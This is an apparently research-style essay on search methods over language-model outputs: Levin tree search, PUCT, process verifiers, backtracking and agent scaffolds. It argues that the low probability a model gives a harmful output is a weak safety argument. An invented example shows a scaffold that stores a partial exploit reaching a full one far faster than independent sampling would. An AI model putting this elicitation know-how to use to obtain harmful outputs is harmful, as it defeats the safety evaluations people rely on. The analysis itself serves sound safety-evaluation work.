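A better order of expansion would not help in general. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (Orseau and Lelis, 2021) proves a nearly matching lower bound for any tree search, including one that ignores the proposer. The proof uses a tree that splits at the root into many separate chains. After the search has expanded some of these nodes, in any order, the only solution is placed two steps further down the chain where depth divided by probability is lowest so far. The search has then expanded at least (d − 2)/π nodes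 without testing the solution, where d is the solution's depth and π is its probability. With ten billion equally likely chains and a solution at depth 10, this is 8 × 10¹⁰ expansions, close to the upper bound of 10¹¹.

This is a worst case, in which the solution is in the last place that particular search reaches. A search with good information from another source can do much better. Orseau and Lelis give the extreme example of a perfect guide that rules out every wrong branch, so that a solution at depth 10 takes 11 expansions. Ranking by probability alone has no such guide, so it still needs many expansions in the worst case to find a solution to which the model gives low probability.

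### Many wordings and single rare steps

Levin tree search can be far slower than sampling when many different paths lead to success. Its bound depends only on the solution path with the lowest ratio of depth to probability, while sampling benefits from the combined probability of all the solution paths. Orseau and colleagues describe a tree that splits evenly in two at each step, where half the nodes at some depth are solutions. Sampling to that depth succeeds after two tries on average. If that depth is 20, Levin tree search must expand about a million nodes before it tests any solution.

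Text has this structure. The 200-token plan described earlier has 2¹⁸⁰ equally good wordings, with a combined probability of one in a million. Sampling finds it after about 200 million tokens. If a Levin tree search over single tokens can recognise the plan only in a finished answer, it would first expand every shorter text, about 10⁶⁰ of them. A plan's total probability therefore indicates how easily sampling would find it, but the plan can be much harder to find with this kind of search.

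In some puzzles, the search avoids the problem by merging nodes that lead to the same position. Orseau and colleagues allow this only if the proposer's probabilities depend on the current position alone. A language model's probabilities depend on all the text so far, so two wordings of the same partial plan can result in different probabilities for what comes next.

A solution may also be improbable because of a single step. If nine of its ten steps each have a probability of 0.9 and the tenth has 10⁻¹⁰, the bound is about 2.6 × 10¹¹. Orseau and colleagues suggest mixing the proposer's probabilities with equal probabilities for every option. With four options per step and a 1% weight on the equal probabilities, the improbable step's probability rises to 0.0025 and the bound falls to about 11,000. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same mixture raises that probability only to 10⁻⁷, but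 the bound still falls by a factor of about 900. A safety argument that depends on one very improbable step is therefore weak against anyone who can change how the search ranks its options.

Orseau and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A neural network supplied the probabilities of the four possible moves.

| Method | Levels solved | Total nodes expanded |
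|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search with equal probabilities, up to 100,000 nodes per level | 88 | 94.4 million |
| One sample per level | 669 | 0.09 million |
| Up to 200 samples per level | 881 | 5.8 million |
| Levin tree search with the network | 1,000 | 6.6 million |
| The same, with 1% equal probabilities mixed in | 1,000 | 5.0 million |
| LAMA, a conventional planning program | 1,000 | 3.2 million |

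Levin tree search solved all 119 levels that 200 samples per level had failed to solve, including hard ones that the network never solved during training. Rare solutions still took many expansions to find, and two of the 1,000 levels accounted for about 3.9 million of the 6.6 million expansions. The 1% mixture reduced the number of expansions for the hardest levels and slightly increased it for the easy ones.

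### Language models as the guide

*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2025) applied Levin tree search to language models. Each step in the tree is a "thought", a short piece of text such as one move in a puzzle. Nobody can list every possible thought, so each expansion samples three from the model, with temperature 0.8 and top-k 50, and removes duplicates.

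Because of the sampling, the bound covers only answers in the sampled tree. Pendurkar and Sharon prove that the number of expansions is at most the lowest d/π among the finished answers in that tree, and that the number of thoughts generated is at most three times that. If the sampled tree contains no correct answer, the bound does not limit how long the search takes to find one. Wrong answers also count as finished, and the search stops at the first finished answer it expands, even if that answer is wrong.

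A rare thought first has to appear among the three samples. If its probability is 10⁻⁴, this happens about three times in 10,000. The search expands each node only once, so a larger budget doesn't add samples at that node in the same run.

The solution in the earlier example has ten steps, each with a probability of 10%, and every node has ten equally likely options. Three draws at a node include the right next step 27% of the time, so about one sampled tree in 470,000 contains the complete solution. If the search continues past wrong answers until it has used up each tree, a tree takes about 12,500 expansions on average, and finding the solution takes about 5.8 billion. That is in the middle of the range for the full tree, so sampling the branches does not reduce the number of expansions needed to find the rare solution.

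Two details of Pendurkar and Sharon's program affect how it ranks the rare thoughts it has sampled. First, it keeps each thought's original probability. If it rescaled the probabilities of the three sampled thoughts to add up to 1, three equally improbable thoughts would get a third each and look as good as thoughts the model strongly favours. Second, it adds about 10⁻¹⁴ to every π to avoid dividing by zero. Long thoughts can easily give paths probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁴, and the program ranks such paths against each other almost entirely by depth.

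Temperature can be set separately for ranking. A token's probability p changes with temperature T at the rate (p/T²)(s̄ − s), where s is the token's score and s̄ is the probability-weighted average score. Raising the temperature therefore moves probability from tokens that score above the average to tokens that score below it. Pendurkar and Sharon conclude that higher temperatures slow the search when the model already favours the solution. They also state a limit on how quickly the bound can grow, but the last step of that proof requires the score gap to be at most a certain size, while their definition makes it at least that size. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on this step.

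The four-token example from earlier, with scores of 5, 2, 0 and −5, shows both effects. For a path of ten top-scoring tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases d/π from about 17 to 151. For a path with nine top-scoring tokens and one with a score of −5, the same change reduces d/π from about 380,000 to 22,000. Whoever runs the search can thus lower d/π for rare paths by raising it for common ones.

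Pendurkar and Sharon varied the ranking temperature on four-step Blocksworld puzzles, where the task is to find moves that rearrange a set of blocks. With Llama 3.2 3B, a temperature of 0.01 solved about 4.5% within 5 seconds but levelled off near 8.5%. Temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5 started lower, at around 3.5% to 3.8%, but reached 10.5% to 12% by 20 seconds. At temperature 2, the search spread across too many branches and solved about 2%. The percentages in their main results are consistent with a set of 84 puzzles, which would make the gap between 8.5% and 12% about three puzzles.

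The experiments compared Levin tree search with guided depth-first search, which keeps extending the best-looking branch and backtracks only when it reaches a dead end. If the options for the first step are nearly tied and depth-first search picks the wrong one, it can use its whole search budget on that branch. Besides Blocksworld, the tests included PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems that require several deductions, and sorting five numbers by swapping pairs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by two of the four models.

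| Task | Llama 8B, Levin | Llama 8B, depth-first | Llama 3B, Levin | Llama 3B, depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 steps | 33.3 | 20.0 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| Blocksworld, 4 steps | 28.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| Blocksworld, 6 steps | 17.8 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Blocksworld, 8 steps | 10.6 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Blocksworld, 10 steps | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocksworld, 12 steps | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
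| PrOntoQA | 70.4 | 49.0 | 27.8 | 18.8 |
| Sorting | 47.0 | 47.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 |

Levin tree search did at least as well in every row, and the same held for the other two models. The budgets were large enough for depth-first search to finish an answer to every problem. On Blocksworld and PrOntoQA, depth-first search also made extra model calls to judge its thoughts, while Levin tree search used only the probabilities it already had. Depth-first search occasionally did better with smaller budgets. On four-step Blocksworld with a budget of 15 thoughts, for example, it was slightly ahead because it finishes an answer sooner.

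Success fell steeply as solutions got longer. This is expected, because each extra step multiplies the path's probability by a number below 1, though longer puzzles are also harder in other ways. Pendurkar and Sharon say that the quality of the model's probabilities limits the method. A run ended at the first finished answer, so a correct answer ranked slightly lower counted as a failure, and the scores therefore don't measure what the search could reach. With an evaluator to reject wrong answers, the same search could have continued. The models are also small and old by current standards.

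### Adding a value estimate: the PUCT rule

The program AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, combined the proposer's probabilities with estimates of who was winning. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe its search, which repeats four operations. It follows the tree from the current position to a position it has not yet explored, adds new positions to the tree, estimates who will win from there, and uses the result to update the average for every move along the path. To choose a move at each position on the way down, it uses a version of a rule called PUCT, which picks the move with the highest total of

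Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is its prior (the probability that the proposer gives it), N is the number of visits to the position, and n is the number of visits to the move itself. The constant c sets the size of the bonus. A move with a high prior starts with a large bonus, which shrinks as the search visits the move. The bonus for a move grows slowly with √N while the search isn't visiting that move.

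Suppose a favourite move has nearly all the prior probability, another move has a prior of 10⁻⁴, and c is 1. After N visits to the favourite, its bonus is about 1/√N, while the unvisited move's bonus is 10⁻⁴ × √N. If the two moves have the same value, the search first tries the rare move when these bonuses are equal, at N = 10⁴. If the rare move's value starts 0.1 lower, its bonus must also make up that difference. This requires √N to be about 1,000, so the search first tries the move after about 10⁶ visits.

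| Prior | Visits before first try, equal values | Rare move starts 0.1 lower | 0.1 lower, with c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | 260 | 120 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 1 million | 58,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 10 billion | 400 million |

When all moves have equal estimated values, the search takes about 1/P simulations to first try a rare move, where P is the model's probability for that move. This is about the same as in repeated sampling. If the rare move's estimated value starts well below the others, the wait grows with the square of 1/P, so a hundredfold drop in P can make it ten thousand times longer. A larger exploration constant, c, shortens this wait. Silver and colleagues set c to 5.

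The value a program gives to untried moves matters just as much. AlphaGo scored a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so a gap of 0.1 is 5 percentage points in the chance of winning. Suppose untried moves start at 0. If the favourite move has a value of 0.1, the move with a prior of 10⁻⁴ is first tried after a million visits. If the favourite has a value of −0.1, that move is first tried after about 100, as long as no likelier moves remain untried. A search can therefore try improbable moves very early when the likelier ones look bad.

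After a move's first visit, its value estimate largely determines how often the search visits it again. Suppose the rare move gets its first visit after a million visits to the favourite, and its estimated value is 0.2 higher. Its bonus drops from 0.1 to 0.05, but it keeps receiving nearly every visit for as long as its average stays higher. If its estimated value is instead 0.3 lower, the search doesn't try it again until about 36 million visits, even if the first estimate was wrong.

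The search may still find a good move too late to choose it. AlphaGo played the move with the most visits, so a move discovered after the leading move had received a million visits would need about a million visits of its own to overtake it. The version that played matches searched longer when the most-visited move was not the highest-valued one.

Orseau and Lelis point out that PUCT has no guarantee on search effort in single-player puzzles. The older guarantee that its values eventually become correct may also fail when a learned estimate replaces real outcomes. Levin tree search has a firm bound on search effort, but unlike PUCT it can't take advantage of a promising result.

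The choice of proposer also affected AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues trained one network to predict human moves, then improved a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The improved network won more than 80% of games against the original when neither used search, yet AlphaGo played better when the original supplied the priors. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because humans choose a more varied set of promising moves. Wu and colleagues' maths results were similar, in that reinforcement learning raised first-attempt scores but the trained model often missed answers that the base model found with many samples.

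### Moves 37 and 78

In March 2016, a later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Two moves from that match are famous, and people often cite the same figure, one in 10,000, for both.

AlphaGo played the first, move 37 of the second game, on a part of the board where professionals would not normally play it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the move a one in 10,000 "chance of being used", which could easily mean the chance that AlphaGo would choose it. But in a transcript on Coconote of the 2017 film *AlphaGo*, a team member recalls looking inside the program and finding a one in 10,000 probability that a human player would have made the move.

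The figure is thus the proposer's forecast of human play, and the whole program might still have chosen move 37 nearly every time. Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo, explained in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that human-like preferences guide the search at first, but that the search can override them when it finds moves with better outcomes. By the calculation above, the search needs about 10,000 visits to reach a move with a prior of 10⁻⁴ if the move's starting value is competitive. The version that Silver and colleagues describe ran 40 search threads, each capable of about 1,000 fast simulated games a second from an empty board, so 10,000 visits would probably have taken seconds.

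The prior used in the search may have differed from the reported figure, since AlphaGo also adjusted its priors with a temperature setting. Either way, the program played a move that was very improbable under the proposer. Someone judging the move's rarity from the proposer alone would not have expected the program to play it.

Lee Sedol won the fourth game. According to Maddison, AlphaGo had given his move 78 a one in 10,000 chance of being played. This figure is also a forecast of human play, but for the opponent's reply. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Demis Hassabis (2016) reported that AlphaGo had held a strong position, that commentators thought move 78 brilliant, and that the program made a mistake at move 79.

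A low prior can explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for the move, since its earlier searches would have explored few positions that followed such an unlikely reply. If a position several moves ahead receives only 5,000 visits, a reply with a prior of 10⁻⁴ may not get any. But AlphaGo still went wrong after Lee had played the move, when it could search from the actual position, so its value estimates or its priors for the moves that followed were probably at fault too. Maddison said soon after the match that it was hard to tell which weakness had lost the game.

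A search can also find improbable moves in Go more easily than improbable sentences. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, and AlphaGo's search stored a prior for every one, so it could eventually try each of them. A language-model search usually has only the few candidates it has sampled, and PUCT can't give a bonus to a step that isn't among them.

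## Tree search that scores partial answers

If an evaluator can judge unfinished answers, a tree search can get an answer right one step at a time instead of all in one attempt. It can resample each step until the evaluator accepts it, then go on to the next. The search may then need only a hundred model calls to find an answer that repeated sampling of whole answers would almost never produce.

Suppose an answer needs d steps, and the proposer gets each step right with probability p, provided the earlier steps are right. A sampled answer gets every step right with probability pᵈ, so sampling whole answers takes 1/pᵈ tries on average. With a reliable check after each step, each step takes 1/p tries on average, so all d steps take d/p. For ten steps with p = 0.1, the average is ten billion whole answers without the checks and 100 single steps with them.

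*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a very simple case, that checking partial answers takes far fewer model calls than sampling whole ones. A model writes D tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the string of all zeros counts as a success. Sampling whole strings until one succeeds takes an average of D × 2ᴰ model calls. Redrawing each token until a process verifier accepts it takes an average of 2D calls, where a process verifier is an evaluator that checks whether an unfinished string can still become a success. For 20 tokens, the averages are about 21 million and 40.

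Stepwise checking also solves the problem that a step can be worded in many ways, because p includes the probability of every wording the evaluator would accept. In the 200-token plan from earlier, only 20 of the token choices mattered. If the evaluator checked the plan after each of those 20 tokens, a search would find the plan after generating about 220 tokens, rather than the 200 million that repeated sampling needs.

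Scoring partial answers helps much less when a single step accounts for most of the improbability. The average total number of tries is the sum of the average number each step needs, so the rarest step contributes most of it. The earlier path with nine steps at 0.9 and one at 10⁻¹⁰ still takes about ten billion tries.

### A fixed number of candidates per step

Search programs often draw a fixed number of candidates, m, at each step and keep the best. If each candidate is right with probability p, at least one of the m is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. If the evaluator always keeps a right candidate when there is one, a run of d steps succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − p)ᵐ)ᵈ. The table shows the results for d = 10 and p = 0.1. Its last column assumes that the search restarts from the beginning as soon as a step has no right candidate.

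| Candidates per step | Chance that one run succeeds | Average candidates drawn before a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 11 billion |
| 3 | 0.0002% | 1.9 million |
| 5 | 0.013% | 64,000 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 2,100 |
| 20 | 27% | 440 |
| 50 | 95% | 510 |
| No limit, drawn one at a time | 100% | 100 |

With five candidates per step, a developer who watched a thousand runs would probably see no success. But the search would succeed after an average of 64,000 candidates, far fewer than 11 billion.

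Longer answers need only slightly more candidates per step. With 100 steps and a 0.1 probability of getting each one right, the probability of the whole answer falls to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but 72 candidates per step are enough for a 95% chance of success. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If the proposer's chance of producing a correct next step is at least α, the number of tries needed per step is proportional to 1/α times the logarithm of the answer's length. The paper's program outputs "I don't know" if it runs out of tries.

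In practice, developers usually have to limit the search. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's report on a model trained to reason, describes an attempt to use Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that AlphaGo used. Because generating tokens creates an exponentially larger search space than chess, the company capped how far the search could extend each node. The company warns that such a cap can leave the model stuck in local optima, which are partial answers that look better than the nearby alternatives even though better ones exist elsewhere. The calculation above suggests that one way this can happen is for the right next step to be missing from the candidates. With a cap of five candidates and p at 0.1, it is missing 59% of the time, and the search has to continue from a wrong step.

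DeepSeek-AI also had trouble training an evaluator for such small steps. It aimed to improve the model by training it repeatedly on the results of its own searches. It acknowledges in its report that tree search can improve answers when a good evaluator already exists. The attempt is therefore weak evidence about what a search can find with a better evaluator.

Many programs use steps longer than a single token. *DeepSearch* (2025), which uses tree search while training a model, adds 256 tokens at a time and allows about 64 steps. It tested lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens and found that longer steps made the search less likely to reach correct solutions. This fits the calculation, since the model must get more tokens right before the next check.

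### When progress shows only at the end

Tree search loses its advantage over plain sampling if nothing distinguishes a good partial answer from a bad one. Suppose a lock has ten dials of ten digits each, and a proposer guesses digits at random. If each dial clicks when its digit is right, opening the lock takes about 100 guesses. If the lock clicks only when all ten digits are right, every partial code gets the same score. A search that draws five candidates for each dial must then choose among them blindly, so each finished code is still right with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The search draws 50 digits per code, while plain sampling has the same chance of success with ten.

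There are cases in between. If the evaluator can check progress only after every k steps, the proposer has to get k steps right at once, which takes 1/pᵏ tries on average. For ten steps at 0.1:

| Steps between checks | Average tries | Total steps generated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | 100 billion |

The number of tries needed depends far more on the longest stretch without feedback than on the length of the whole answer. A 100-step answer with a check after every second step takes about 5,000 tries to find, even though its probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

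Botta and colleagues prove that some tasks are hard for every search method that lacks this feedback. In their example, a model writes D bits, and the search must find a string with an even number of ones that the model can produce. The model picks every bit but the last at random, then sets the last bit to make the number of ones odd, unless the earlier bits match one secret string. The model can therefore produce only one valid string, which the search has to find by trial. Botta and colleagues say this takes at least 2ᴰ⁻¹ model calls on average. The true figure is probably about half that, because a search through every possibility finds the secret string halfway through on average, but it still doubles with each added bit. A process verifier that checked only the even-number rule would not help, because any unfinished string can still end with an even number of ones.

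In that example, the model gives half of all strings a probability of exactly zero. Botta and colleagues also prove that a task can be hard when every string has positive probability. The task is to choose some of D given numbers that add up to a target. Checking a finished choice only requires adding up the chosen numbers, but finding one that works is NP-hard. A fast general method for it would also solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check, and no such method is known. An evaluator that could tell whether a half-finished choice can still reach the target would make the search easy, but it would have to solve the same kind of problem.

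Some searches score unfinished answers with the proposer's own probabilities and use an evaluator only at the end. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, analyse one such method, beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial answers, extends each one, and keeps the most probable results. In their version, the program estimates these probabilities by counting samples, so wrong continuations can look likely after a few chance draws and displace the right one. They construct a case where each right token has a probability of 1/50 and ordinary beam search loses the right answer at least half the time, even with 156 samples per partial answer.

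He and colleagues prove that ignoring continuations that appear in too few samples greatly reduces the number of samples needed, but their proof covers only answers whose every beginning is more probable than any other text of the same length. They also give an example where this condition fails and a search that keeps one partial answer loses the right one at least three times in four, however many samples it draws. Such a search can therefore find long answers with far fewer samples, but it tends to discard answers to which the proposer assigns less probability than their rivals. Finding those answers requires an evaluator that scores partial answers by something other than the proposer's probability.

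### When the evaluator makes mistakes

An evaluator that accepts some wrong steps causes more errors when right steps are rare. Suppose the model proposes a right step with probability p, and the evaluator accepts every right step and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The first step it accepts is then right with probability p/(p + (1 − p)f), and the answer is correct only if all ten steps are right.

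| Chance of a right step | Wrong steps accepted | Accepted step is right | All ten steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 99% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 69% | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 91% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |

A run has a good chance of success only if f is below about p/d. If each of ten right steps has a probability of one in a million, the evaluator can accept at most about one in ten million wrong steps. A proof checker can meet that standard, but a learned evaluator probably can't.

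Restarts can make up for moderate errors if there is a reliable test for finished answers. In the table's third row, the search succeeds in one run out of 41, and each run draws about 69 candidates. That is about 2,800 candidates per success, still far fewer than ten billion.

An evaluator that rejects right steps may only slow the search, or it may make it fail. If it rejects half of the right steps at random, the search takes twice as long. Balcan and colleagues point out that the program can often generate another candidate. Generating more candidates doesn't help if the evaluator rejects the same kind of step every time, as it might with a good step that looks odd. AlphaGo's evaluator did not reject move 37 in this way. Botta and colleagues expect a verifier's accuracy to depend on how much the partial answer differs from its training data, so unusual plans may be the ones it judges least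 accurately.

The evaluator has to judge progress as well as correctness. Balcan and colleagues note that a verifier may accept a step that follows logically but makes no progress. A partial proof made of true but irrelevant statements would pass every check without getting closer to the theorem. Their result therefore assumes that any accepted partial answer can still lead to a complete one.

Another problem with choosing the highest-scoring candidate is that each score contains some random error, and the highest of many scores is likely to include a large error in its favour. Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse this problem in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* for process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of a solution. Suppose a right step deserves a score two standard deviations above the wrong ones, where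 one standard deviation is the typical size of the error. A single right step gets the top score about 67% of the time among ten candidates, but only about 42% of the time among 50. Adding candidates makes it likelier that the right step is available, but it also adds wrong steps that could outscore it.

Joo and Klabjan assume that these errors are largest at the start of an answer, when the outcome is furthest away. A search that drops the right branch early can't recover it later. Keeping several branches makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Their method keeps a varied set of high-scoring branches, and it improved on ordinary search with the same evaluator by 17% to 35% on average.

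Poor evaluators can make guided search worse than sampling. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), guided search with one sample did over 20% better than repeated sampling in one comparison. With 32 samples, it did about 5% worse, and the gap grew on harder problems. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, reports that learned evaluators still perform worse than perfect ones and that additional search can reduce accuracy. For a safety argument, this means guided search may miss a rare harmful answer that many independent samples would find.

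*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small evaluator errors build up even when the program doesn't simply pick the top-scoring step. The evaluator estimates the chance that the proposer would successfully finish a partial answer, and the program samples each next step in proportion to its prior probability multiplied by this estimate. In the paper's example, a model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and any string containing c fails. The evaluator's estimates are exact except after an a, when they are slightly too high.

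If that estimate is 10% too high, the program writes *a* about 52.4% of the time, when it should write *a* and *b* equally often. After 10,000 letters, it has written about 5,240 *a*'s on average, nearly five standard deviations above the correct average of 5,000. Every string is still valid, but the program produces strings that correct sampling would hardly ever produce. Accumulated errors like this could make one kind of successful plan far more common than another.

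In their other example, the model writes bits, the reward rises with the number of ones, and the evaluator lags one step behind. Correct guidance would make the program write a 1 about 73% of the time. The lagging evaluator gives 0 and 1 the same score when the program chooses between them, so the program writes a 1 only half the time, as it would with no evaluator. The score at the next step shows whether the last bit was a good choice, but a program that only moves forward can't use this information.

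### Backing up after a mistake

A program that can erase recent steps can use information that arrives after it has taken them. Botta and colleagues tested this with a small model trained to write correctly nested brackets. The model completed 94% of unusual prompts correctly. They collected 441 cases where it made a mistake and restarted it just before each mistake. From there, it reached a correct ending only 33.1% of the time. They then had it erase some tokens first and continue from the earlier point.

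| Tokens erased | Correct endings |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

The researchers chose these starting points because the model failed there, so the 33.1% doesn't represent its usual performance. The results suggest that the model often went wrong several tokens before the visible mistake, so redrawing only the last token would leave the earlier problem in place.

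In this experiment, the researchers already knew where the mistakes were. They next trained a very simple verifier to detect mistakes, and let the program back up when the verifier flagged one. With up to four retreats of six tokens each, accuracy on the same cases reached 92.1%. The verifier's training data included those cases, so a separate test on 10,000 new prompts is more informative. In that test, backing up reduced errors from 462 to 200 with plain sampling, and from 240 to 179 with top-p at 0.9.

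Rohatgi and colleagues developed VGB, an algorithm with a guarantee that can back up as it searches. It moves around the tree at random, choosing at each point between going forward to any next step and going back to the previous one, in proportion to each move's weight. A forward move's weight is the step's prior times the evaluator's estimate for the resulting partial answer, and the backward move's weight is the estimate for the current partial answer. For the sake of the proof, VGB also stays where it is half the time.

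Suppose the evaluator gives the current partial answer a 20% chance of success. If the estimates for the next steps, weighted by their priors, also average 20%, the program is equally likely to move forward or back. If they average only 2%, it goes back with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.02), or about 91%. The program can thus correct for an overly optimistic estimate once it has looked one step further.

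The main guarantee requires the evaluator to score finished answers exactly and every unfinished one to within some factor. If that factor is fixed, the number of moves in a run grows roughly with H², where H is the number of steps in an answer. The program may need to repeat the run about H times before it ends on a finished answer, so the total grows roughly with H³. Sampling whole answers, by comparison, can require a number of tries that grows exponentially with H. The search also produces finished answers in almost exactly the right proportions, so errors along the way no longer build up as they did with the letters a and b. The researchers note that a known modification reduces the total to about H².

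Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for an evaluator whose errors are small only on average. The number of moves then grows with H⁵, and the algorithm ensures only that most of the answers it should produce don't become too much rarer than they should be. In their experiments, VGB usually produced a better mix of answers than a program that only moves forward, but it generally used more computation.

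The condition on unfinished answers is hard to meet when success is rare. In the example with ten steps at 0.1, a partial answer with one right step has a 10⁻⁹ chance of success if the proposer finishes it unaided, and one with a wrong first step has no chance. The evaluator has to distinguish the two, but an error of 0.001 either way would hide the difference. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a limit on the absolute size of the errors isn't enough for any efficient algorithm.

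Developers often train evaluators by letting the proposer finish many partial answers and recording how often it succeeds. If its chance of success is 10⁻⁹, those records would almost certainly contain only failures. Rarity can therefore protect against a search whose evaluator was trained only on the proposer's own attempts. It protects much less if the evaluator can detect progress in other ways, such as running tests on each part of a program or comparing each step with a list of subgoals.

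### What a search can reach

Botta and colleagues separated the effects of proposer and evaluator by having CodeLlama, a code-writing model, produce test cases for a simple function. Without backing up, 66.0% of the requested test cases were correct and distinct. Backing up on random alarms gave 66.3%, compared with 71.4% using the trained verifier and 71.9% using a perfect one. A better evaluator could therefore add only half a percentage point here, so the remaining failures probably came from the proposer.

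The proposer can also be a group of models. The result of Balcan and colleagues still holds if different models are good at different steps, for example one at calculus and another at geometry. Suppose an answer has ten steps, and one model gets five of them right half the time and the other five once in a thousand tries, while a second model does the reverse. Each model alone has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of producing the whole answer. A search that asks both models for every step and can reliably check each one needs about 40 candidate steps on average.

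The rarity claim, that harmful outputs are too improbable for a search to find within its budget, therefore can't rest on the probability of the whole output. Suppose a developer correctly measures that a harmful plan has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ under the proposer. A search might need 100 candidates or ten billion to find it, or might reject it every time, depending on how the improbability is spread over the steps and what the evaluator can recognise. The search can find the plan after few candidates even if nobody designed the evaluator to favour harm. If the evaluator scores progress on an ordinary task, and the harmful plan makes good progress on that task, the search will keep the plan's steps. PUCT can favour an improbable step in the same way once it has tried it.

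## Agent programs that change what the model is asked

A scaffold writes a new prompt for each call, whereas repeated sampling reuses the same prompt and tree search extends answers to it. When a coding agent's program fails, the next prompt usually contains the program, the error message and perhaps some notes from earlier attempts. The model's weights stay the same, but the probabilities of its answers change because they depend on the whole prompt. An answer's probability may rise from one in a million on the first call to one in five on the fortieth.

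### Adding up the histories

Let c₁ be the first prompt and x₁ the model's output. A tool, such as a test program, returns a result o₁, and the scaffold builds the next prompt, c₂, from everything recorded so far. A history is the whole sequence of outputs and results up to the last call. Its probability is

π(x₁ | c₁) × E(o₁ | x₁) × π(x₂ | c₂) × E(o₂ | x₁, o₁, x₂) × …

Here π(x | c) is the probability that the model writes x when given prompt c, and E is the probability that the tool returns a particular result. The probability of an outcome is the sum of these products over every history that contains it. A test that uses only the first prompt measures just the first factor of each product.

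In an invented example, the outcome is an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a security flaw. On the first call, the model writes a full exploit with probability 10⁻⁶ and a partial one with probability 10⁻³. An evaluator recognises the partial exploit, and the scaffold stores it and includes it in every later prompt. With the partial exploit in the prompt, the model writes the full one with probability 0.2.

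The model can produce the full exploit within two calls in three ways. It can write it on the first call (10⁻⁶), on the second call after a useless first attempt (about 10⁻⁶), or after first writing the partial exploit (10⁻³ × 0.2, or 2 × 10⁻⁴). The total probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, and 99% of it comes from the third way.

Let W be the average number of calls until the full exploit appears. The first call adds 1 to the total. With probability 0.001 it produces the partial exploit, and the full one then takes another 1/0.2 = 5 calls on average. With probability 0.998999 it produces neither, and the average number of calls remaining is again W. So W = 1 + 0.001 × 5 + 0.998999 × W, which gives W ≈ 1,004. Sampling independently from the first prompt would take a million calls on average.

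| Calls | Chance of the full exploit, independent samples | Chance when the scaffold stores the partial exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000002 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0055 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | almost 1 |

The chances in the second column hardly depend on the probability that the first call produces the full exploit. If that probability were 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶, independent sampling would take a trillion calls, but the scaffold would take about 1,005.

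Part of this saving comes from keeping partial successes, as a tree search with stepwise checks does. If every full exploit begins with the partial one, an answer that reaches the partial exploit continues to the full one about once in a thousand times (10⁻⁶/10⁻³). A search that kept the partial text and resampled only the rest would take about 2,000 calls. The new prompt, which might add an error message and a request to fix the code, raises the chance of continuing to one in five. In the version with 10⁻¹², resampling the rest would take a billion calls, so nearly all of the further saving comes from the new prompt.

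The scaffold still depends on its evaluator. If the evaluator recognised only one partial exploit in ten, the average number of calls would rise to about 9,900. If every prompt the scaffold could build gave the full exploit a probability of at most q, the chance of finding it in T calls would be at most T × q. Here q must be at least 0.2, the probability under the most favourable prompt, so the 10⁻⁶ measured on the first prompt can't be used as q.

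### Likely programs with unlikely outputs

A scaffold that runs code can also return text that the model would almost never write itself. Suppose a user wants the first 10,000 digits of the square root of 7,919. If the model wrote each digit correctly with 99% probability, it would get all 10,000 right with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But a short program can calculate them, and the model might write such a program correctly 90% of the time. The scaffold would then return the right digits at least 90% of the time.

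The probability that one call leads to output y is the sum, over all programs z, of π(z | c) × R(y | z), where R(y | z) is the probability that running z produces y. The model's probability of writing y directly doesn't appear in this sum. A limit on the length of the model's answers doesn't limit the length of y, since a program can print far more text than it contains.

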